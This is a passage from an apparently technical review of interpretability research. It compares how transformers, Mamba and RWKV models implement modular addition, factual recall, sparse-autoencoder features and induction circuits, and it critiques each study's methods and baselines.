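Both algorithms arrive at 96°, the angle for 4. But 6 and 13 are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre and the pizza algorithm has little signal for telling 4 from 3 or 5. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8%. When they kept three, it was 91.4%.

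Two main measures distinguish the algorithms. The first is how similarly the output responds to a small change in each input's vector. The pizza algorithm adds the inputs before doing anything else, so the two responses should be the same. Their similarity was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the one with learned attention. The second measure is how much the score of the correct answer varies for reasons other than the difference $a-b$, on a scale from 0 to 1. This was 0.17 with constant attention, as the pizza formula predicts, and 0.85 with learned attention.

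Zhong and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. As the share of learned attention rose, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza pattern to the clock pattern, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Some networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed a strict test for circular number vectors, and the main comparison excludes the rest.

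### Recovering a shared algorithm

Two papers from 2025 argue, for different reasons, that these networks have more in common than this suggests. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe the networks more abstractly, comparing the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently.

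The proposed shared algorithm is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one find, for example, a number modulo 15 from its remainders modulo 3 and 5. The numbers from 0 to 14 that leave remainder 1 when divided by 3 are 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, and of these only 4 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5.

Circles can do the same. With $k=5$, the 15 numbers fall on three points of the circle, one for each remainder modulo 3, and with $k=3$ they fall on five points, one for each remainder modulo 5. If the network adds the clock scores from both circles, the correct answer, 4, scores 2, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 10 and 13, score 1.31.

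Networks often learn frequencies that don't divide the modulus, and they have no useful alternative when the modulus is a prime such as 59. McCracken and colleagues replace exact cosets with approximate ones, sets of numbers that lie close together on a given circle. With a frequency of $k=2$ and a modulus of 15, the neighbours of 4 are 11 and 12. Each circle narrows the answer to such a neighbourhood, and several circles together single out the answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, their bound implies that five random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than 0.5, out of a maximum score of 5. Earlier studies of networks with learned number vectors had found between three and seven frequencies.

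This description is so general that networks are partly guaranteed to fit it. If a neuron's input rises and falls as a single wave around the circle, the neuron will be active on an approximate coset, whatever the rest of the network does. The more informative finding is that neurons do behave this way. McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, over a wide range of training settings, and the networks usually remained accurate. With a modulus of 66, the networks also tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets, which they might not have done if the resemblance to the theorem were a coincidence. Zhong and colleagues' non-circular networks would be a good place to look for exceptions.

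*On the geometry and topology of representations*, by an overlapping group, makes a more direct challenge, because it disputes what the "clock" networks were doing in the first place. It starts from the finding that the input to a first-layer neuron is usually close to

$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R),$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are shifts learned in training. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the neurons' joint activity forms a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If they vary independently, it forms a torus, the surface of a ring. The clock's circle can't arise in either case.

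The paper then examined the trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published. For one frequency in the clock model, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the first-layer neurons' inputs, which formed the same disc as in the pizza model. Across 703 trained networks, the pattern of shifts was nearly identical with constant and with learned attention. The two were about 0.02 apart on a standard measure of distance between distributions, while a network that added its inputs without attention was 0.10 and 0.12 away from them. Zhong and colleagues' measures still separate their two models, but the difference no longer looks like one between a clock algorithm and a pizza algorithm.

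### Choosing a level of description

One design stood out because it formed a torus when the network received its two inputs side by side instead of added together. *On the geometry and topology of representations* still counts this as universality, because adding coordinates in pairs flattens the torus into the disc, which puts both shapes in one class. That is reasonable, but so is saying that the two designs learn different shapes. The table applies four descriptions to small networks that have learned modular addition.

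| Description | Two seeds of one design | Inputs added, compared with inputs side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Which answers the network gives | Same | Same |
| General method: several waves that jointly pick out the answer | Same | Same |
| Shape of first-layer activity | Usually the same | Different: disc and torus |
| Which frequencies the network uses | Often different | Often different |

Only the third row gives evidence about architecture. The descriptions in the first two rows are too coarse to separate these designs. The frequencies vary between seeds, so a difference between architectures there could be chance. For a port, the most informative level of description is one at which models trained from different seeds match but a different architecture could plausibly differ. The cause of the difference is also clear here, since a network that adds its inputs before any neuron receives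 them cannot form the torus.

Researchers can describe the same mechanism in still more detail. Zhong and colleagues checked the feed-forward layer's output on every input and showed that the layer doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains this doubling as a form of numerical integration. Two networks might both double the angle but use different methods.

Whether a large network resembles a small one also depends on the level of description. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, which uses one addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. Like the small networks, it represents numbers on circles. But its circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, even when the question is which month comes six months after August. A small network trained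 only on months would use periods that fit 12.

Some descriptions reflect the researcher's choices more than anything the network learned. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) trained two kinds of network on modular addition and counted the independent ways that small weight changes could alter the outputs. For a modulus of 5, an ordinary feed-forward network scored 100, while a network built to share its parameters across remainders scored 4. Both were perfectly accurate. But when the researchers restricted the ordinary network's weight changes to a shared form, the same trained network also scored 4. For moduli of 5 and 7, networks with random weights gave the same scores as trained ones, so the measure reflects the design and the chosen description, and does not show that training produced any modular structure. Researchers who port a method and report a difference between architectures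 can guard against this by applying the measure to untrained copies of both models and to several trained seeds.

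## Recurrent language models: steering, prediction lenses and fact localisation

In 2024, two papers applied methods developed on transformers to recurrent language models, which had only recently begun to match transformers of the same size. Paulo and colleagues tested whether three such methods still worked on Mamba and RWKV. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) examined whether Mamba recalls facts in the same places as a transformer does. The first paper mainly tests whether methods transfer to a new architecture, while the second also tests whether findings do.

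### Steering vectors, lenses and probes

Paulo and colleagues compared Mamba 2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size. Both models were trained on the same dataset, SlimPajama, so any difference between them is less likely to come from training data, though it could still be due to chance.

The steering experiments used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and survival instinct. The contrasting prompts ended in opposite answer letters, and the score was the change in the probability of the behaviour. The largest shift was about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and about 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. These figures aren't a direct comparison of how steerable the two models are, because they concern different behaviours and each comes from whichever layer worked best. Steering had little or no effect on several behaviours, such as sycophancy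 and refusal.

The second method was the tuned lens. If $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, the two lenses are

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U, \qquad \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell),$$

where training sets $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ separately for each layer. Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4 3b. They scored them by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. As in transformers, the tuned lens's perplexity fell steadily with depth.

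The logit lens had much higher perplexity in Mamba's early layers than in RWKV's because Mamba has tied embeddings, meaning that it uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn final vectors into token scores. In early layers the residual stream is still close to the current token's vector, so the lenses read out the current token instead of a prediction of the next one. This effect has nothing to do with recurrence, and a transformer with tied embeddings should show it too.

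The third method was probing for knowledge that a model doesn't express. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A logistic-regression probe averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM.

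The averages combine very different scores for individual tasks. On Mamba this probe scored 0.97 for sentiment but 0.46 for modular addition. The fine-tuned Mamba itself scored only 0.59 on hard Alice questions about modular addition, so there was probably little correct knowledge for a probe to find.

All three methods need only the residual stream, so they were likely to work whether or not Mamba and transformers share algorithms. Their success is therefore little evidence either way. Paulo and colleagues expected the lens to work, partly because similar readouts had already worked on image classifiers with residual connections. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites their study as evidence that methods transfer, and treats whether conclusions transfer between model families as a separate open question.

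### Steering and reading the recurrent state

Paulo and colleagues also introduced a method for the recurrent state, which transformers lack. State steering computes the steering vector from the state $s_\ell$ instead of the residual stream:

$$\text{state vector}_\ell = \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid \text{opposite}].$$

Because the state carries over from token to token, a single change can affect a whole reply. For free text, Paulo and colleagues added the vector once, at the last token before the reply, whereas ordinary steering adds it at every token. When they asked RWKV-v5 for a story about dogs and added a vector that contrasted "Use French" with "Write in English", the model wrote the story in French. This is a selected example, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

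On the multiple-choice questions, state steering changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV. Combining it with ordinary steering usually had slightly more effect than either alone, but always less than the sum of the two. Paulo and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary steering already changes the state. This is plausible, because each layer uses the residual stream to compute what it writes to the state, so a vector added to the stream also changes what later layers store. They did not test this explanation, but one could do so by adding the vector to the residual stream while holding the state at its unsteered value, and measuring how much of the effect disappears.

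Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, returned to the state with a newer tool, the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in an activation would alter the final layer's residual stream, averaged over many texts, and uses that average to translate the activation into vocabulary. For the state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the translation is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

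where $Z$ is the sum of the final layer's residual vectors at the current and later tokens. Unlike the tuned lens, it doesn't require training a decoder.

They tested the lens on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. One prompt asks which country borders the US state containing the Space Needle to the north. The answer is Canada, and the intermediate concept is Seattle. They scored each lens from 0 to 1 on how highly it ranked such concepts. The table gives Mamba-2's scores on three of the six task types.

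| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Correcting typos | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

Shuffling the state's coordinates before reading it cut the state's score on multi-step facts to 0.021, so the vector's larger size alone does not explain the gain. In the Space Needle prompt, the state lens at layer 28 ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" fell out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", and returned at the last token. The pattern differed for other concepts. In a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, for example, "May" was readable in the residual stream but never in the state.

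A concept that is readable in the state may still not affect the answer. Wang and Reid removed up to ten lens directions at a time from Mamba-2's state, and the model still gave all 37 answers it had originally got right. However, steering the state towards a target word brought that word into the model's top five predictions in 258 of 335 trials, while steering in the opposite direction never did.

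In Wang and Reid's experiments, the effect of combined steering varied between versions of Mamba. Adding the state edit to a residual edit gained 9 successes in 446 trials on Mamba-1 and 42 in 335 on Mamba-2, but lost 36 in 728 on Mamba-3. On two-step questions, editing Mamba-3's state alone produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and combining the two edits produced it in none. If the edits only overlapped, adding the second should make no difference rather than reduce the number of successes. The edits may overshoot when both push the state in the same direction, but Wang and Reid did not identify the mechanism. Barez and colleagues still list how to trace causal effects across state updates as a question that earlier work on transformers has not addressed.

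### Where Mamba recalls facts

Sharma and colleagues tested a riskier prediction. Earlier work on transformers gave a two-stage account of how a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in". Early and middle feed-forward layers add facts about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token, and attention later moves the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. Mamba has neither feed-forward layers nor attention, so it could easily have recalled facts in another way.

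A Mamba layer adds a vector $o$ to the residual stream, where

$$o = W_o\,(s \otimes g)$$

and $\otimes$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The vector $s$ carries information from earlier tokens. To compute it, the layer multiplies the stream by a matrix $W_a$, mixes each token with the three before it in a short convolution, and passes the result through the recurrent state. The gate $g$ depends only on the current token, through another matrix, $W_g$.

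Sharma and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, on 400 facts. For example, they patched activations from "Michael Jordan professionally played" into a run on the same prompt about Pelé, and measured how far the answer moved from soccer back to basketball. They ran the same experiments on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size, as a positive control.

Restoring the residual stream in Mamba had large effects at the subject's last token in early and middle layers, and at the prompt's last token in late layers. Transformers show the same two sites. The late effect is nearly inevitable, because the model computes its answer from the residual stream at the prompt's last token. Some early effect at the subject is also inevitable, because the two prompts differ only there.

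The more informative result is that the effect stayed at the subject until late in the network. Up to layer 46 of 64, restoring the subject's last token had a strong effect and restoring the prompt's last token had almost none. After layer 46, restoring the prompt's last token recovered nearly the whole answer. The decisive information therefore moved within a few layers, even though Mamba could have spread the subject's identity gradually across the rest of the prompt, since a recurrent layer passes information forward at every token.

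*Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports a similar shift from the subject's token to the final token during factual recall. Patching the subject's token changed the answer in 90–100% of cases in early and middle layers and in 2–4% in late layers. Patching the final token changed the answer in about 2.4% of cases in early layers and in 88–97% in later layers.

Mamba's components matched those of transformers less well. The output of Mamba's recurrent path, $s$, had strong effects only at the late site, as attention does in transformers. No Mamba component played the role of feed-forward layers, which act mainly at the early site. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak. When Sharma and colleagues blocked each path in turn, blocking the output of $W_o$ did the most damage at the early site, and they concluded that $W_o$ was the strongest mediator at both sites. In Trott's terms,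 the two architectures match in function and roughly in position, but not in how their components relate to one another.

### Editing facts

Sharma and colleagues also tried to change individual facts with ROME, a method for editing transformers. ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. To make a model answer "England" when asked which country Emmanuel Macron is president of, it finds the key $k_*$ that represents Macron and a value $v_*$ that produces the new answer. It then adds a matrix $\Delta$ such that

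$$(W + \Delta)\,k_* \approx v_*.$$

The matrix $\Delta$ has rank one, so it changes the output along a single direction. An edit scores well if it changes the answer, still works when the question is reworded, and leaves related facts unchanged.

In transformers, ROME edits a feed-forward matrix. Mamba has no feed-forward layers, so Sharma and colleagues tried editing each of its three large matrices in turn, using 2,000 facts.

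| Matrix | What it feeds | Result of editing |
|---|---|---|
| $W_a$ | The convolution and recurrent state | Edits in early layers often fail when the question is reworded |
| $W_g$ | The gate | Works in many layers, with sudden drops at some middle layers |
| $W_o$ | The residual stream | Best overall, with a decline after about layer 43 |

Editing any of the three matrices gave high scores over a range of early to middle layers. ROME is therefore usable on Mamba, but these results are weak evidence about where Mamba stores facts, because edits that succeed in so many places don't single out one location. Sharma and colleagues also cite earlier work on transformers showing that the places causal tracing identifies are not necessarily the best places to edit.

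In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether a single linear map could replace the computation that extracts a fact after the model has processed the subject. They estimated a map for each relation, such as a country and its capital, from five examples. The maps retrieved more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. In both models, the maps did badly on relations with many possible answers.

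### Cutting the links between tokens

Attention knockout was the hardest method to transfer. In a transformer, a researcher sets the attention weight between two tokens to zero and checks whether the answer suffers. Mamba's recurrent step has an implicit counterpart to that weight. Token $k$ contributes to the output at a later token $q$ with the strength

$$M_{q,k} = C_q\left(\prod_{i=k+1}^{q} A_i\right)B_k,$$

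where $B_k$ writes to the state, each $A_i$ fades it and $C_q$ reads from it. Setting $M_{q,k}$ to zero does not fully separate the tokens, however. The convolution has already copied information from token $k$ into the next three tokens, and a nonlinear function after it makes that information hard to subtract. When Sharma and colleagues removed only the direct contribution, Mamba could often still refer to the token.

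They therefore replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average value, ten layers at a time, on 700 facts. This blocks the token's information from reaching any later token through those layers. Blocking the subject did the most damage in the early layers, where the model has to assemble a name from several tokens, and in layers 43–48. The second range agrees with the causal tracing. Blocking the remaining tokens, which specify the relation, reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 50% in the early-middle layers.

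Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, cut individual links between tokens. They compared Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba with GPT-2 on 672 facts that all their main models recalled correctly. In every model, cutting the link from the subject to the last token in the later-middle layers clearly harmed performance, and this held across several model sizes. The result supports Sharma and colleagues' main finding with a different intervention and more models.

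Endy and colleagues also report that GPT-2 depended on the relation tokens in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on them only in later layers. GPT-2 and nearly all the Llama 3 and Mistral models they tested relied heavily on the first token of the prompt, but the Mamba models did not.

The difference in results for relation tokens may come partly from the method. Mamba's convolution gives the last token direct access to the three tokens before it, which often belong to the relation. Endy and colleagues cut the recurrent link, which leaves that route open. Sharma and colleagues intervened before the convolution and found an early dependence on those tokens. The two measurements aren't equivalent, because Sharma and colleagues blocked information to all later tokens, not just the last. Still, a missing effect in Endy and colleagues' results is weaker evidence than a large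 one, and they acknowledge that their method can't explain the role of the convolution.

Other work suggests that the convolution matters. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes a minimal circuit for recalling items from earlier in the prompt, in which the convolution pairs each token with the previous one before the state stores the pair. However, that circuit retrieves information from the prompt rather than facts stored in the weights.

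Endy and colleagues found that when they stopped Mamba-1's last token from drawing on itself in the final nine layers, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Mamba-2 did not show this effect. The effect remains unexplained, which makes late-layer knockouts in Mamba-1 hard to interpret.

### Later evidence on localisation

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, argue that Mamba concentrates factual knowledge in relatively few parts of its activations. They disrupted parts of Mamba-130M that respond strongly to changes in how fast the state updates, and measured perplexity on nine types of fact. Perplexity rose for all nine, with increases ranging from 46% for continents to 475% for capitals. In a small transformer, it changed much less and often fell.

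The contrast is large, but it doesn't establish that the knowledge is concentrated, because the selection procedure classed 668 of 768 candidate parts as sensitive. Disrupting equally many randomly chosen parts would show whether the selected parts matter especially for facts or whether Mamba tolerates damage less well.

The account of transformers that Mamba was compared against is also disputed. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) rejects the idea of a single localised retrieval step, as its title indicates. Causal tracing can't rule out this paper's view, because restoring one site may recover an answer that the model could also have produced by another route. Sharma and colleagues' comparison would still hold if the account of transformers were revised, since they applied the same test to both architectures, but it is safer to conclude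 that both models respond to patching at the same sites than that both store facts there.

Sharma and colleagues suggested that the similarity comes from reading left to right. A model that reads this way can recognise a subject only once it reaches the subject's last token, so training may lead it to recall facts there, whatever its architecture. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) partly tests this explanation, because diffusion models don't have to work from left to right. It traced facts in four models, including the diffusion model Dream and the left-to-right model Qwen, and found the same early site at the subject's last token in all four.

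This is evidence that left-to-right processing is not a necessary cause. But Dream alone is a weak test, because its developers initialised it from Qwen's weights and it may have inherited the site from Qwen. A diffusion model trained from scratch would be a better test, because it could recognise the subject at any of the subject's tokens.

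## Transformer and Mamba features compared

The fact recall experiments compare two architectures on one kind of behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked more broadly how many of the features that SAEs find in a transformer have a counterpart in Mamba. They also measured how well features match when the architecture stays the same, which makes their study a good example for other work that applies a method to a new architecture.

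### The setup and the measure

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, with Mamba-130M, which has 24. The two models are similar in size and were trained on the same dataset, the Pile. The researchers trained an SAE on the residual stream after every layer of both models, then ran the models on one million tokens and recorded how strongly each feature activated on each token. Because the models use the same tokenizer, their features' activations can be compared token by token.

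The score for a Pythia feature $i$ is the highest correlation it reaches with any Mamba feature:

$$\rho_i = \max_j \,\mathrm{corr}(v_i, w_j),$$

where $v_i$ lists the strength of feature $i$ on each of the million tokens and $w_j$ does the same for Mamba feature $j$. A score of 1 means that the two features rise and fall in exact proportion. The search covers all 24 Mamba layers, or 589,824 features.

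The average score was 0.681, which means little by itself. Picking the best of nearly 600,000 candidates raises the score even for unrelated features, and chance differences in SAE training lower it even for two SAEs trained on the same model. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement, comparing Pythia's features with three other sets of features.

| Partner for Pythia's features | Average best correlation | Drop from the row above |
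|---|---|---|
| New SAEs trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 | 0.194 (from a perfect 1) |
| SAEs trained on a seed variant of Pythia | 0.725 | 0.081 |
| SAEs trained on Mamba | 0.681 | 0.044 |
| Random SAEs of matching size and sparsity | Below about 0.2 | |

Changing the architecture lowered the average score by 0.044 beyond the effect of changing the seed. Reseeding the model lowered it by nearly twice as much, and retraining the SAE by more than four times as much. Mamba's score was 0.319 short of a perfect match, but 0.275 of that gap also appears between two transformers of the same design. Without these baselines, a reader might have attributed the whole gap to the architecture.

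For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the Mamba score was within 0.05 of the seed variant's score. But the middle 90% of differences (Mamba minus seed variant) ran from −0.23 to 0.07, so a minority of features had clearly worse matches in Mamba than in another Pythia model.

### How far to trust the 0.044

Subtracting one average from another assumes that the three sources of mismatch add up, which is not quite true. If each change introduced independent noise, the correlations would multiply instead. Retraining the SAE would then preserve 81% of the correlation, reseeding 90% (0.725/0.806) and changing the architecture 94% (0.681/0.725). The three sources rank in the same order as they do with subtraction, but their relative sizes differ.

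The losses can also overlap. If an SAE finds a feature in one training run and misses it in the next, that feature scores badly in every row, so a change of architecture can't lower its score much further. Mamba also has twice as many layers as Pythia, and so offers twice as many features to choose from. Both effects could make the architecture's contribution look smaller than it is. The study used one seed variant of Pythia and none of Mamba, so it can't show how much the 0.044 would vary between pairs of models.

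Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison under other conditions. The last two columns below are differences between their averages.

| Condition | Same model, new SAEs | Seed variant | Mamba | Drop from reseeding | Drop from architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 | 0.081 | 0.044 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.701 | 0.062 | 0.032 |
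| TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.745 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 | 0.031 | 0.055 |

The 2.8-billion-parameter check partly answers the objection that the main models are very small, because features match better in the larger models. However, changing the architecture lowers the match more than reseeding does at this size, and the same is true for code. The second large Pythia is a release labelled v0, which may differ from the first in more than its seed. If so, reseeding alone would probably lower the match by even less than 0.031. Architecture therefore matters less than the random seed for the small models on general text, but not everywhere. The drop from architecture is small in every row, between 0.03 and 0.06.

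The difference may not be small for other architectures. When Wang and colleagues matched Pythia's features to RWKV's, the average similarity was 0.61, which is 0.115 below the seed variant. Matching RWKV's features to Pythia's gave 0.49. RWKV may represent text differently, or its SAEs may be worse. Retraining the SAEs on RWKV and comparing the two sets would help separate these explanations, but the study reports no such baseline.

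### Which features match

Neurons match much less well than SAE features. Pythia's feed-forward neurons had an average correlation of 0.291 with their best match in Mamba, against 0.078 for a random baseline. Fewer than 15% of neurons scored above 0.4, while more than 55% of SAE features scored above 0.7. Neurons also vary between seeds, so these results don't show that architecture affects neurons more than features. Gurnee and colleagues, cited in the first version of Wang and colleagues' paper, found that only 1–5% of neurons were universal across transformers trained from different random seeds. Neurons are therefore poorly suited to comparing architectures, whereas SAE features agree well enough between seeds for a difference due to architecture to be visible.

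More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a Mamba partner with a correlation above 0.95. The best-matched features are also the simplest, and most of them respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a digit. These matches are weak evidence of universality. Every language model has to represent the current token, and the residual stream starts as an embedding of it, so these features would probably match even if the two models processed the token differently afterwards.

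More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. For example, a Pythia feature for kinds of written works and a Mamba feature for words about books, videos and events had a correlation of only 0.355. Two features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different instances of it. Features that scored below 0.2 mostly had no recognisable meaning. Wang and colleagues found the same trend when they used GPT-4o to rate the complexity of many features, although its ratings explained only 29% of the variation in human ratings of 64 features.

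A low score may mean that Mamba lacks the feature, or that it has a version with somewhat different preferences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, they could not identify any feature specific to one architecture. They try to correct for complexity by subtracting each feature's seed-variant score from its Mamba score, since more complex features score lower on both. This is sensible, but it shows only that a feature matches unusually badly in Mamba. A researcher would still have to look at the feature to find out why.

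Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. A feature in layer $l$ of Pythia's 12 layers most often matched one near layer $2l$ of Mamba's 24. The early layers deviated slightly from this pattern, with Mamba's first seven tending to match Pythia's first three. More of Mamba's layers seem to represent simple features, which would also explain why the average is higher from Mamba to Pythia, at 0.74.

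### A comparison without baselines

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* that 99.98% of the features in a middle layer of Mamba-130M align with a feature in Pythia-70M. They used ten times as much text as Wang and colleagues and scored each pair by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

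Every Mamba feature's best score lay between 0.234 and 0.412, and Nagaraj and colleagues chose 0.35 as the threshold for alignment after seeing that range. Two equally common features at the threshold share only about half of their active tokens. Chance could produce scores in this range if the features are active often enough. Two unrelated features each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33, while two each active on 1% would score about 0.005.

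The study has no random baseline and no seed variant, and its two dictionaries differ in size (12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia). Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they would need random pairs to set a firmer threshold. Without them, the 99.98% figure adds very little to the evidence for universality. The 0.681 figure is stronger evidence, although it looks much less impressive.

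### Shared data

Both of Wang and colleagues' models learned from the same text, which may be why their features are similar. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) provides some evidence that data has a large influence. It compared how similarly models answer questions. Among base models, the answers of a Mamba model and a transformer from the Falcon3 family were more similar to each other than to those of transformers from the Llama and Mistral families. The paper suggests that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning.

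Other evidence suggests that architecture plays a larger role. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models that read left to right had more similar representations to one another than to FLAN-T5's encoder, which reads in both directions. On one measure, architecture predicted similarity better than the developer or data source did, though a second measure did not separate the groups. These results are compatible with a real convergence that depends on architecture and mostly reflects shared data statistics, but the paper lacks the data to distinguish this interpretation from others.

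Shared data is a control when testing the claim that different architectures learn similar features from the same data. It is a problem only for the stronger claim that networks converge because they all represent the same world. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) calls separating shared data from shared world structure an open question. One could compare the two influences directly by training both architectures on each of two different text collections and checking whether features match better within a collection or within an architecture.

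Researchers could also improve the comparison by using several seeds of each architecture. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) trained Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models with multiple seeds each. SAEs trained on those models would show whether a gap of 0.044 exceeds the ordinary variation between pairs of models. Training SAEs on untrained copies of the two models would also help, by showing how much of the match comes from the input tokens alone.

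### Correlation and use

Two features that activate on the same tokens may affect their models' outputs differently. One might influence the prediction of the next word while the other has no effect on it. SAEs make this problem worse because a feature in the dictionary may not be a unit that the model uses.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M with different random seeds. The SAEs shared only 42% of their features, and larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. This test is stricter than Wang and colleagues' because it pairs features one to one and compares the directions in the SAEs' weights. Paulo and Belrose also found that basic SAEs, which Wang and colleagues used in their main experiment, are more stable than TopK SAEs. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide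 up a model's activity rather than a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

The unstable features may not matter much. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that features which recur across SAE seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Comparing architectures on only those features would therefore remove much of the noise behind the 0.806.

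However, even a close match can fail a causal test. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched SAE features to 22 known features and measured the effect of removing each one. Better matches tended to have more specific effects (correlation 0.657). But in a deliberately degraded SAE, one feature with a similarity of 0.92 to its target never activated when the target appeared alone. To show that two models use a feature in the same way, researchers must intervene in both.

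### Induction in Mamba

Wang and colleagues intervened on a circuit without using their matched features. They studied induction, which a transformer performs with two attention heads. One stores "Mrs" at the position of "Dalloway", and the other finds "Dalloway" when "Mrs" appears again.

To find the equivalent in Mamba-130M, they used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replacement can affect the output only through chosen routes. Their inputs were random sequences in which a token $A$ was followed by $B$, and $A$ appeared again between 8 and 128 tokens later. They worked backwards from the model's score for $B$:

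1. **Which layer's state matters?** They replaced the recurrent state just before the second $A$, one layer at a time. In layer 17 this lowered the score for $B$ by 8 to 10 points. In no other layer did it lower the score by more than about 2.
2. **Where does the information enter that state?** Replacing layer 17's input at the token after $B$ lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. Replacing it at $B$ itself had almost no effect.
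3. **How does it get there?** Layer 17's short convolution mixes each token with the three before it. Replacing either $A$ or $B$ among the convolution's inputs lowered the score by at least 8 points.

Mamba's convolution therefore does the job of the transformer's first head by combining $A$ with $B$, and its recurrent state does that of the second by keeping the pair until $A$ returns. Unlike the transformer, Mamba stores the pair one token late, so in "Mrs Dalloway said" it would write the pair into the state at "said".

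Wang and colleagues conclude that the two architectures implement the same induction algorithm. Their result is stronger evidence of universality than the feature scores, because the interventions could have shown that Mamba combines the tokens some other way. In Trott's terms, the circuits match in function and in how their components relate. But the evidence comes from a single Mamba model, and Wang and colleagues did not quantify how similar the circuits are.

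### Indirect object identification

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found the same shift in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, about three months before Wang and colleagues' first version appeared. They studied Mamba-370M on prompts that name three people and then say that two of them give a gift. If Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, the model should name Lucas as the recipient. This task, indirect object identification, is a standard test case because earlier work had traced its circuit in GPT-2 Small.

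Several experiments suggested that layer 39 of 48 is a bottleneck. In one, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso blocked task-relevant information from moving between tokens in every layer, then unblocked layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was in every set of layers they needed to unblock.

They then noticed that names seemed to enter this layer's state one token late. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have moved the names. To find out which, they patched the convolution's inputs separately for the current token, the one before it, and so on. At the position after a name, only the input from one token back mattered, so layer 39's convolution was responsible.

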